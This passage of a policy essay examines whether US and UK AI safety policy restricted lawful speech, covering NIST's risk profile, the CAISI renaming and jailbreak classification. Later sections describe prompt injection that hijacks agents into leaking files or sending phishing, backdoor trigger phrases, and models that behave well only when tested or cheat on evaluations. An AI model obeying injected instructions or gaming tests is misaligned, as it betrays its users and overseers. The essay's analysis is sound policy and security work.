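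The order's definition and its reporting duty together support a much stronger argument than the one the Media Research Center makes. NIST was to write the tests, and under the definition a test could look for discriminatory answers. A developer would then have had to report its score to the government, along with the steps it had taken to raise the score. For a chatbot, those steps would often be output restrictions, so the duty could have led developers to make their chatbots refuse requests without any official asking them to.

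The rest of the section, however, is evidence against the censorship view. Until NIST's guidance was ready, companies had to report only tests concerning biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, self-replication, and "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". The first three have nothing to do with opinions, though a suspicious reader might take the last to include swaying voters. Biden defined the models in question, "dual-use foundation models", by their ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out powerful cyberattacks, or to escape human control by deception. The reporting section also sets no standard that models must meet, and gives the Commerce Department no power to stop a release.

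Elsewhere, Biden did ask for limits on what models produce. He told the Energy Department to build tools for detecting outputs that might represent nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and to develop "model guardrails" against them. He told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help with such weapons. Regulating publication could raise First Amendment concerns, but both instructions concern weapons, and Biden limited the Energy Department's testing to guarding against those threats.

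The section on synthetic content, meaning material that algorithms have generated or heavily altered, is the part closest to the old quarrel over disinformation, but it is milder than that history would suggest. Biden asked the Commerce Department for a report on ways to trace where content comes from, label it (with a watermark, for example) and detect it. Guidance was to follow, and then the White House budget office was to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content, so that people could trust official material. The section lists only two things that AI should be prevented from making, which are sexual images of children and intimate images of real people without their consent. Labelling a picture adds information without removing the picture. A government could still abuse a labelling scheme, for instance by attaching warnings to genuine footage that embarrassed it,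 but nothing in that section ordered private companies to label anything.

The government did try to shape what models say, but Sacks exaggerates how far it went. Biden wanted models to refuse to help with weapons, and he encouraged developers to look for bias. Nothing in the order's sections on safety and security supports Sacks's statement that using AI to censor Americans "was in the Biden executive order."

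### NIST's list of harms

One of the order's first instructions was for NIST to write a companion to its existing AI risk management framework, covering generative AI, which produces text and images. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also called the generative AI profile or AI 600-1, is the best evidence for the claim that the government's idea of harm included lawful speech. Here are its twelve risks, sorted by what they concern.

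| Risk, in NIST's terms | What it covers | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Weapons |
| Information Security | Easier hacking; attacks on AI systems themselves | Hacking |
| Confabulation | Confident false statements | Speech |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime, stereotyping | Speech, some of it unlawful |
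| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Stereotypes, worse results for some groups, overly uniform output | Speech and discrimination |
| Information Integrity | False or misleading content, accidental or deliberate | Speech |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Sexual images of children; intimate images without consent | Speech, much of it unlawful |
| Data Privacy | Leaks of personal information and guesses about it | Other |
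| Environmental Impacts | Energy use and emissions | Other |
| Human-AI Configuration | Over-reliance on AI, emotional attachment to it | Other |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | Other |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Unvetted data and software from third parties | Other |

Five of the twelve risks NIST lists concern what a model says or depicts, and two concern weapons or hacking. The First Amendment does not protect child abuse images or true threats, so governments may restrict some of the content in those five. But it does protect most hateful remarks, most stereotypes and many falsehoods. NIST's description of the information integrity risk includes content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction or acknowledge uncertainties", which would cover most campaign speeches. A footnote shows that NIST took its definition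 of information integrity from a 2022 White House plan for research on the subject, which links the list to the administration's wider work on false information.

NIST also suggested many actions for companies, including several that would displease people who already distrusted the agency. It suggested that companies consider "objectionable, offensive, discriminatory, invalid or untruthful output" when they sort systems by risk, fact-check generated information, look for patterns associated with misinformation, and set criteria for the kinds of queries an application should refuse. It also advised having a plan to halt the development or deployment of any system whose risk is unacceptable. NIST linked this advice to three of its twelve risks, which were weapons, information security and information integrity, so false content was a possible reason to shut a system down, as nerve agents were.

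Other parts of NIST's guidance count against the critics' view. Much of its advice on information integrity is about provenance, or recording where content came from. NIST acknowledged in a footnote that people disagree about when a difference in how AI treats two groups counts as a harm, and it chose examples in which somebody ended up worse off than with no AI. It warned that restrictions can do damage too, since distressed people who confide in a chatbot react badly to unhelpful answers. Its suggestion about refusals lets each company decide which queries to turn away.

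Even so, this is the best supported of the four claims. Critics can point to NIST's published list of AI dangers, which included lawful speech. They can add that the evidence for the weapons risk was rather thin at the time. NIST noted in 2024 that, according to recent research, language models gave would-be biological attackers little help beyond an ordinary web search. Models have become far more capable since, but in 2024 someone could reasonably have wondered why a safety document devoted so much space to untruthful output.

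### Whether voluntary guidance was really voluntary

To show that a list of harms amounts to censorship in the strict sense, critics need evidence of coercion. NIST described its framework as "intended for voluntary use", and no company broke a law by ignoring it. Defenders of the policy usually end their argument with these facts, but critics have three reasons to think they don't settle the question.

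In his executive order on AI, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to work NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", through regulation or otherwise. Biden therefore expected some of the voluntary guidance to become compulsory. But the plan covered businesses such as power companies, and the rules for them were unlikely to include advice on offensive content. The plan does not prove that the government would have imposed similar requirements on chatbots.

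Voluntary standards can also acquire weight in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) told readers that developers who adopted the profile's practices might be able to cite them in their defence against regulators, or against people suing over negligence, bias or copyright. A cautious general counsel would recommend adopting them. This incentive is real, and it could make companies restrict lawful output that they would otherwise have allowed. But a possible defence in a future lawsuit is very different from the conduct the Supreme Court considered in *Vullo*, where a regulator allegedly offered Lloyd's leniency in return for dropping gun groups.

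The third is Andreessen's account of private meetings in 2024, at which he said officials promised to shield two or three big AI companies from competition and "dictate what they do". When a clip of him telling the story circulated again in March 2026, Sacks answered "True" in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, and added that the officials had since gone to work for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Where the officials later worked has no bearing on what they said in the meetings, and the quoted remarks are about the structure of an industry, with no mention of speech. If officials did say this, it would show that they wanted control over AI companies, which might well have extended to content.

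One reply to this view is that no one has shown that a developer changed a model's answer because a federal official threatened the company. Even the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, the social media case, who had angry emails from the White House to Facebook, failed to establish standing.

Andreessen himself has given an explanation that doesn't involve officials. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that AI companies had watched social media companies take a decade to build a "censorship machine" and had decided to build theirs at the start. He said that large groups of employees wrote the policies and encoded them into the systems, and that most of the staff agreed with the politics involved (UnHerd, 2024). If he is right, the government had no need to threaten the companies, and the chatbots' slant would be a private choice, which the First Amendment protects even if critics and customers object.

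The critics' rejoinder is that jawboning leaves few traces. An official can make a point by telephone, and a company that has given way has little reason to advertise it. Zuckerberg's complaint about pressure over covid posts became public about three years after the events. Hageman, writing about the National Science Foundation's grants for moderation tools, accused the agency of a "years-long, intentional effort" to hide its part in them, in Hageman's words. And in March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, asked NIST for documents and messages that mention "misinformation", "disinformation" or similar ideas, arguing that Americans have a right to know whether their government was planning to limit AI-generated speech, as Allen (2025) reported. (A search for those words would turn up the generative AI profile itself, along with much of the correspondence about drafting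 it.)

This reply deserved considerable weight in early 2025 but deserves less now, because Trump's appointees have controlled the records of the Commerce Department and other agencies since he returned to office. On his first day, Trump ordered an inquiry into the previous administration's treatment of speech. Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, and the companies have had good reason to please an administration that wants stories of censorship. Evidence of threats over chatbot answers could still emerge, but the lack of any documented case counts more against the claim now that the accusers, rather than Biden's officials, hold the records.

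The claim about coercion is therefore the weakest of the four, and the charge of censorship in the strict sense depends on it. Without it, the critics still have a serious complaint that federal agencies used the language of security for matters of opinion and gave companies legal and commercial reasons to go along. The underlying worry, according to Cruz's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee, is that unelected officials have too much power "regardless of who occupies the White House".

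### A few models and most information

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen blamed "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" for trying to impose their views on AI, and predicted that AI would become "the control layer for everything in the world", as quoted by Fortune (2023). By the end of 2024 he was telling Weiss that political control of AI was a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media, "maybe a million times". These figures are rhetorical, but they reflect his argument that people will encounter AI in schools, hospitals and government offices, where they can't switch to another app.

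In the same interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, Andreessen explained the political theory behind his position. He drew on James Burnham, a twentieth-century writer who argued that modern societies hand power to a class of expert managers. These experts are supposed to steer everyone in beneficial directions, but Andreessen thinks they often steer badly. Someone with this view would be alarmed by a government institute of specialists set up to write voluntary practices for the AI systems that will answer everyone's questions, even before it did anything.

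Part of the claim has support in NIST's own profile. There NIST warns about "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so fail in the same way, and about large models acting as "bottlenecks" that can pass their flaws to every product built on them. NIST had job markets and creative work in mind as well as information, but the mechanism is the one Andreessen fears, in which a developer trains a slant into one widely used model and so spreads it to thousands of services.

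The critics' worry is also stronger than they usually present it, because a model's omissions are harder to notice than a platform's deletions. When Facebook deletes a post, the author notices and can complain, and several such authors became plaintiffs in *Missouri v. Biden*. When a chatbot leaves an argument out of its answer, nobody has lost a post, and the user may never learn that the argument exists. The user can still ask another model or search the web, and people remain free to publish the argument themselves. How much the omission matters depends on how many independent models there are and how often people check one against another. Andreessen granted in 2024 that the danger he described lay mostly ahead, since AI was "not in charge yet". His forecast is plausible, and it would make any federal interference more serious, but it isn't evidence that any took place.

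The view that AI safety policy is censorship explains why the Media Research Center cares so much about open-source AI. If anyone can download a model, anyone can inspect it for bias and modify it, and no official or company controls the only copy. The group wanted Trump to go further than he did, and complained that his administration had "simply rebranded" the AI Safety Institute instead of dismantling it. Biden's order credited open models with "substantial benefits to innovation" but listed the removal of safeguards among their security risks. The Media Research Center sees the ability to remove safeguards as the purpose of open models. But a method that removes a model's restrictions on discussing immigration can usually remove its restrictions on discussing nerve agents too.

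## The view that security testing should continue without rules on speech

Someone who dislikes federal guidance on offensive or untruthful chatbots can still want the government to test whether chatbots help people make nerve agents. The Trump administration took roughly this position in 2025. Officials proposed to keep the testers, limit them to dangers such as hacking and weapons, and drop the guidance on bias and false information. One of them, Sacks, thought Biden's AI order provided for censorship, so this camp overlaps with the previous one. Peter Kyle, a British Labour minister with no stake in the American dispute, took a similar position at about the same time.

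### Lutnick renames the institute

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He named no regulation or act of censorship. The complaint also fits the institute badly, because its national security work was organising tests for chemical, biological and cyber dangers, and Lutnick kept those tests. The guidance that offended critics dealt with bias and false information, which NIST had mostly not presented as matters of national security.

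Lutnick then promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick probably meant rules about speech by the first "standards" and security benchmarks by the second. The case for continuing security testing without rules on speech depends on that distinction, which he did not explain.

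Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that testing and guidance would continue, with more attention to the commercial potential of AI. In a statement posted by Chris MacKenzie, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. The Media Research Center, which opposed the testing programme, also judged that little had changed, and had complained that the administration "simply rebranded" the institute.

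### The old mission and the new one

They were right about the tests but less right about the rest. The Commerce Department published a strategic vision for the old institute in May 2024. The left-hand column below draws on three accounts of it: *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) from ANSI, which coordinates American industrial standards; Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024); and the department's own announcement. The right-hand column comes from Lutnick's statement.

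| Subject | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | "national security, public safety, and individual rights" | "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Testing | Advanced models and systems, to identify and evaluate new risks | Capabilities that may endanger national security, in unclassified tests under voluntary agreements |
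| Guidance | How to assess risks and reduce them | How to measure and improve the security of AI systems |
| Other countries | Support for global coordination on AI safety | Defence of US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad; US dominance of standards |
| Reason for the work | "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" | "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" |

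The loss of "individual rights" was to be expected from an administration that objected to the civil rights provisions in Biden's order. The loss of "public safety" is more surprising, because a model that gives dangerous medical advice may kill people without threatening national security, and a complaint about that advice has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Lutnick's statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

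The change in the line about other countries has little to do with the dispute over speech. In 2024 the department wanted to coordinate with foreign governments, and in 2025 Lutnick wanted CAISI to protect American companies from them. Among other tasks concerning foreign rivals, he told it to search adversaries' AI systems for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a system's behavior) and "other covert, malicious behavior." He did not assign the same search of American systems, where a backdoor would do at least as much damage, though a voluntary agreement with an American developer could presumably cover it.

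The institute's practical work continued. According to a NIST page current as of May 2026, the testing taskforce that the institute set up in November 2024 "has continued to expand" under CAISI. NIST lists the centre's 2026 publications, which include assessments of models from the Chinese company Z.ai and an account of joint work with its British counterpart. After the centre was renamed CAISSI, NIST still described the same six tasks as in June 2025, with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

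### The AI Action Plan and NIST's risk framework

Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the White House published a fuller version of the position in its AI Action Plan. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the 23-page plan to Sacks; Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House science office; and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and Trump's national security adviser.

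The *2025 AI Action Plan*, reproduced by AGORA (2025), recommended that CAISI evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with help from agencies that understand weapons and hacking. It also recommended that agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with private companies through existing channels for software flaws. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), on ways to control AI systems, and on making them harder to trick. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, thought that guarding against the weapons risks "should be a bipartisan priority" and that the interpretability proposals were also useful for security.

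On speech, America's AI Action Plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide that any organisation can use to find and handle the risks of its AI systems.

As CSET pointed out, the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so NIST could not have deleted much on that subject. NIST did advise organisations to give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing risk, and to have people with varied backgrounds and expertise assess their systems. This advice concerns the people who examine a model and does not limit the model's output, though someone may reasonably object to a federal agency giving advice on hiring. NIST also mentioned environmental concerns such as the energy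 that large computations use, and listed the planet among the things that AI might harm.

The passages that could affect speech, such as the advice to fact-check output, are mostly in the 2024 profile on generative AI, which Sacks, Kratsios and Rubio did not name. NIST could decide that the instruction covers this document, since it is formally a profile of the framework, but on a literal reading the administration told NIST to revise the wrong text.

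A year later NIST had not finished even that revision. In August 2026, a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) still cited the plan's instruction and said a revised version "is in progress". NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the 2024 profile among the current documents in June 2026. NIST had meanwhile begun a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, with a concept note in April 2026. The delay doesn't prove resistance, since NIST wrote the original framework over three workshops and two public drafts, its planned formal review could have come as late as 2028, and it has lost staff since 2025. Still, an administration that believed the framework was silencing Americans would presumably have moved faster.

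NIST moved faster with its consortium of companies, universities and other bodies that help it develop ways of measuring AI, which began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members new terms. These no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them, and asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". By June, a NIST flyer, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was calling the group "an AI R&D consortium with over 290 members". If Wired's account is right, NIST was still asking its partners to consider the politics of models' output, but with a different slant in mind.

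### Britain's AI Security Institute

Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, and the government promised that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee, that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

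It is unclear what the institute gave up. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that it would "drop its focus on bias, free speech and the risks of AI", which, taken literally, would cover all its work. Kyle said that its work "won't change", as Computer Weekly reported, and told Parliament that the new name suited the priorities its staff had "always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Statements* (2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that the focus had been on security "from the start", as DIGIT reported. If Kyle and Hogarth were right, the institute had little work on opinions to abandon, and the promise to avoid the subject mainly served to reassure people who suspected otherwise.

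Along with the renaming, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team's concerns include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. NIST's profile had listed such images under obscene and abusive content, with its other warnings about what models depict, whereas Kyle treated them as a security matter. Few people in either country would defend the images as free speech, but the example suggests that "security" is also an elastic category, which ministers can stretch to cover any content that almost everyone wants removed.

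The AI Security Institute's mission has stayed broader than its name. It aims "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to its government page, which doesn't limit those risks to security. The institute says on its own site that it tests leading systems before their public release and offers more than £15 million in research grants.

### What a narrow remit gains and loses

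Supporters of testing only for security can point out that this gives testers questions they can answer. A tester can plant a flaw in a program and see whether a model finds it and writes a working attack, and two teams with opposite politics should get the same result. No comparable test exists for whether an answer about immigration is fair. NIST partly conceded this in its 2023 framework, where it said that standards of fairness are difficult to define because perceptions "differ among cultures and may shift depending on application".

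The contrast is less sharp in biology. Nobody can responsibly run the real experiment, so testers have to estimate "uplift", or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. At the end of 2026, CAISI was still asking for public comments on how to do this well, due in February 2027. But uplift is a question of fact, and better experiments can narrow disagreement about it in a way they can't for fairness.

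An agency that works on "demonstrable risks" may ignore the ones nobody has seen yet. How serious this problem is depends on what Lutnick meant by the phrase. If a risk is demonstrable only once it has hurt someone, CAISI could not have tested for AI-designed nerve agents in 2025, which is absurd because that is one of the jobs he gave it. If a risk is demonstrable when a tester can show the dangerous ability in a laboratory, the phrase excludes much less. Sacks, Kratsios and Rubio seem to have read it this second way, because they wrote of "novel national security risks in the near future" and of understanding such risks "as they emerge".

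That still leaves out dangers for which no good test exists. One example is a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, since it would be expected to pass. A strict official could tell CAISI to ignore this danger as speculative. NIST warned in its framework that a risk people can't yet measure isn't necessarily high or low, a sensible principle missing from Lutnick's list. The centre's practice has been broader than its mission text, though. Its research blog has an article about AI agents cheating on evaluations, which is a general problem with models rather than one specific to hacking or chemistry.

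A second argument is that a programme confined to weapons and hacking will survive elections, because neither party wants to help terrorists. The record so far supports this. The American centre kept its voluntary agreements and its taskforce when Trump succeeded Biden, while Biden's order, which had tied testing to civil rights, lasted less than fifteen months. In Britain, a Labour government kept and renamed an institute that a Conservative government had founded. But the American programme has survived only one change of president, to a Republican. A Democratic successor might want to restore "individual rights", and if each new administration rewrites the list of risks, the programme will not be much more durable than Biden's order was.

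The new name also matters because companies deciding whether to cooperate, foreign institutes and engineers looking for a job are more likely to notice a name than a list of six tasks. By removing "safety" and speaking of censorship in the same announcement, Lutnick signaled to the people who had worked there that their employer regarded part of their field as suspect, even though he left most of their duties alone. The harm from this is difficult to measure. The new name may also have saved the institute, which might otherwise have been closed in early 2025. Carson evidently thought the trade-off was worthwhile.

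A narrow remit should also keep testers from violating the First Amendment as interpreted in *Vullo*, because officials who never judge opinions have few occasions to coerce companies over them. This is probably the administration's best reason for the policy, but Sacks, Kratsios and Rubio did not apply it consistently. In the same plan, they told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results where appropriate.

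To test Chinese models, someone at CAISI must choose political questions, perhaps about Taiwan or the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and decide which answers are propaganda. The testing is worthwhile because Chinese law obliges developers to respect the party's line, and people who build products on those models ought to know how that affects the answers. Publishing an evaluation does not suppress anything, and officials may criticise speech. But NIST could have defended its guidance on misinformation in the same way. If a federal agency can harmlessly publish judgements about false or slanted output from Chinese models, the objection to the 2024 profile has to rest on the pressure that federal guidance puts on American companies, not on the agency having views about truth.

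The last argument is that NIST's staff are mostly scientists and engineers, who are good at measuring things but have no special authority on whether a joke is offensive. An agency that took sides on such questions would damage the reputation for neutrality it needs to set standards for everything else. This seems right, but it only shows that NIST is the wrong agency for certain problems, and leaves open who should handle them.

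Some of NIST's old concerns, such as discrimination by hiring software and emotional dependence on a chatbot, have nothing to do with security or speech. In their plan, Sacks, Kratsios and Rubio assigned a few such matters to other agencies. They asked the Labor Department to study the effect of AI on jobs, and the Justice Department to consider rules on faked evidence in court. They named no agency to handle discrimination or emotional dependence. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, would be a natural candidate, but they wanted a review of the investigations it had opened under Biden, in case any of them "unduly burden AI innovation".

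Laws against discrimination in hiring still apply when software does the hiring, but a federal body is no longer expected to work out how to detect such discrimination. NIST argued in 2023 that "highly secure but unfair systems" are undesirable and that an organisation must weigh qualities such as security and fairness against one another. Under a security-only remit, an organisation gets federal help with security but has to work out fairness for itself.

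### Whether the public draws the same line

The separation would be easier to defend if ordinary people also distinguished safety from politics. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of AI Alignment*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about four aims developers might pursue when they adjust what AI systems produce: accuracy and reliability, safety, the reduction of bias, and "aspirational imaginaries", roughly a picture of society as it ought to be. People accused Google of pursuing the last aim when Gemini drew diverse German soldiers.

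In both countries, accuracy and safety had the most support, while reducing bias and the aspirational aim had less, particularly in Germany. Americans supported all four more than Germans did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also examined whether party, ideology, gender, use of AI and attitudes to free speech made a difference. Experience with AI and support for free speech explained more of the variation among Germans, and American answers were more uniform. This suggests that American voters are less divided over chatbots than their politicians are.

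The ranking partly fits the administration's position, since people put safety above correcting bias. But they also put accuracy at the top, and false output was one of the subjects that Sacks, Kratsios and Rubio wanted NIST to stop discussing. The survey was about how the systems should behave, and someone who wants a truthful chatbot may still not want a federal agency to define the truth for it.

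## The view that AI security cannot be separated from limits on outputs

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is behavior the developers did not intend. If a bank's website shows one customer another customer's balance, the bank's engineers can call that a flaw without holding any opinion about speech. Language models have flaws of this kind too, but their developers also intend them not to say certain things, and a jailbreak may violate only that intention. Such a jailbreak counts as a flaw only once someone has decided which outputs to forbid, and that decision is a rule about content.

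Lutnick and Kyle both presented security testing as separate from policing opinions. If the technical argument is right, their testers are partly checking whether rules about content hold up, and officials can promise only that the rules will cover some subjects and not others. The argument doesn't favour either party, since someone who accepts it could conclude that the government should stop testing for jailbreaks, or that it should keep testing and stop treating every limit on a chatbot as censorship.

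### Five defects

The argument applies more to some defects than to others. In the table below, an AI agent is a model that can act through tools such as email.

| Defect | Can an engineer describe it without a rule on content? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model contains a hidden backdoor | Yes | A secret trigger changes the model's behavior, and neither its owner nor its users agreed to that |
| Instructions hidden in an email make an AI agent leak its user's files | Yes | An outsider has taken control of the agent |
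| A jailbreak gets a chatbot to help with a pathogen | No | The user receives the requested answer, which is a flaw only because the developer forbade it |
| A chatbot refuses to write a partisan joke | No | Someone must first decide which jokes a chatbot ought to write |
| A chatbot gives the wrong election date | Partly | A calendar settles that the date is wrong, but whether the error is a security flaw depends on how it got there |

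To describe the backdoor or the leaked files, an engineer has to know who is supposed to control the system, but doesn't need to know what the files contain. In the pathogen case an authorised user gets the requested answer, and in the joke case the user doesn't. Nobody has taken over the system in either case, so any complaint has to be about the text.

Even a backdoor can involve limits on what a model says. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that someone who tampers with training data can plant a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it. But the model's owner would want that phrase removed whatever the model said afterwards, because it lets other people get around the owner's controls.

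Refusing the joke can be a bug in the everyday sense, as Gemini's excessive caution was for Google in 2024. A company that wanted its chatbot to make fun of everyone would want to fix a one-sided refusal. But no attacker gains anything from the refusal, and if the company intended it, the software is working as designed.

An AI model can give a wrong election date in at least three ways, only one of which is an attack from the point of view of someone securing the system. The model may make a mistake, which Vassilev and colleagues would leave out of their catalogue because they exclude failures, such as inaccuracy, that involve no attacker. Someone may plant the false date on a web page so that a chatbot repeats it. This attack is a prompt injection whose victim is the chatbot's user, and the flaw would be the same if the planted text concerned football scores. SC Media describes researchers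 who used this method to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Finally, a user may ask for a leaflet with the wrong date in order to mislead voters. In that case the model has obeyed its user, and only a rule about content can make that a defect.

These defects don't divide neatly into those that involve output restrictions and those that don't, because some output restrictions protect control of a system. An agency that works on who controls a system may therefore also have to restrict what it says. According to Vassilev and colleagues, one defence against people who try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions is to compare the chatbot's answer with the instructions and look for a match. A filter that does this restricts output without taking a view on any subject. A refusal to help with a pathogen takes a view on one narrow subject, and a refusal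 to joke about a senator may take a view on politics. An instruction to drop or defend output restrictions in general would apply to all three.

Developers can often defend against prompt injection without limiting what a model writes. Language models are vulnerable to it because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, a weakness that Vassilev and colleagues compare to an old attack on databases. They advise builders to assume that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output, and to design the surrounding system accordingly. For example, an assistant without permission to send email can't email a user's files to a stranger, even if a hidden instruction tells it to. Fewer such defenses are available for a chatbot that answers questions, because if it is jailbroken, the harm comes from the text itself.

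### How security specialists classify jailbreaks

Vassilev, a NIST scientist, and co-authors from the AI Safety Institute, its British counterpart, the networking company Cisco and Northeastern University published their catalogue in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. They sort attacks by the attacker's aim. Three aims are familiar from ordinary computer security, namely making a system unavailable, making it misperform, and getting at private information. For generative AI they add "misuse enablement", deliberately getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, which includes jailbreaks. Prompt injections by outsiders mostly serve the older aims, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that the victim is often the system's own user.

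The 2025 edition's definition of misuse enablement does not specify what a model's owner restricts. The edition classifies the techniques "without specificity as to the particular kinds of misuse", on the grounds that they are very similar across models and kinds of misuse. Getting a chatbot to give a nerve agent recipe and getting it to tell a rude joke are the same type of attack if the developer has forbidden both. An earlier edition's category of "abuse" included using chatbots to spread disinformation or promote hate speech, SC Media reported. The only example in the 2025 definition is output "that could cause harm to others".

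The new wording is harder to attack as a speech code. It leaves the choice of forbidden subjects to each developer, so a federal standards body no longer has to take a position on them. But every restriction a developer imposes then counts as a security boundary, including restrictions that Andreessen or Cruz would call censorship.

Because the techniques are similar, security work is also hard to separate from limits on outputs in practice. Suppose a federal tester shows a developer that a certain disguise defeats its model's refusals on nerve agents. If the developer trains the model to see through the disguise, the model will probably hold more firmly to its other restrictions too, including any political ones, even though the tester never mentioned politics. How often this happens depends on the defence. Some developers also run classifiers, separate programs that watch for questions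 in one field such as biology, and improving a biology classifier should not affect refusals on other subjects.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute issued the second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. A footnote distinguishes unauthorised access, which means breaking into a system, from unauthorised use, which means misusing legitimate access, and gives jailbreaking as an example of unauthorised use.

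Elsewhere, the same draft treats jailbreaks as a security issue. It defines "model flaws" to include weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and says companies should treat these flaws much as software firms treat bugs, by publishing a policy on how to report them, promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and paying bounties for new discoveries. The draft also acknowledges that safeguards are often "brittle", because a model that declines a harmful request will often comply when someone rephrases it.

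The U.S. AI Safety Institute confined the guidance to deliberate misuse that could harm public safety or national security, so this is not a general defence of output restrictions. The examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. They do not include offensive opinions or false statements, although the glossary repeats the definition of red-teaming from Biden's order, which mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The institute's draft therefore mostly kept to the subjects that Lutnick assigned it five months later, when he renamed it and complained of censorship under the guise of national security. The institute took comments until 15 March 2025. In late 2026, NIST's list of the renamed centre's announcements included the second draft but no final version.

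Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws have had to decide whether jailbreaks count. OpenAI excluded them from the bug bounty it opened in April 2023, saying they were not separate bugs that engineers could fix one by one. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 then offered rewards for "universal" jailbreaks, single methods that work on many forbidden questions, but asked for them in narrow fields such as biological and chemical weapons. In these cases, companies treated a jailbreak like a bug where they had a short list of things that a model must never help with. Prompt injections have fitted existing practice more easily. In June 2025 Microsoft gave an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, to a weakness through which an email could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data.

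### What CAISI measured in Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

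Two of the other tests concerned security. In one, CAISI tried to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. In the other, CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

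The jailbreak figure depends on a rule about content, because a model scores better by saying less, while the hijacking figure needs no such rule, since any agent that obeys a stranger over its user has failed. CAISI restricted its jailbreak test to plainly malicious requests, which few people would defend. Other testers have included more kinds of content. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1, which blocked none of them. According to Fortune (2025), the answers included misinformation and harassment as well as chemical recipes and instructions for cybercrime. The choice of subjects did not affect R1's result, since it failed on all of them. But a model that refused to give the chemical recipes and wrote the misinformation would have scored badly on that test and might have passed CAISI's, though both measure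 resistance to jailbreaks.

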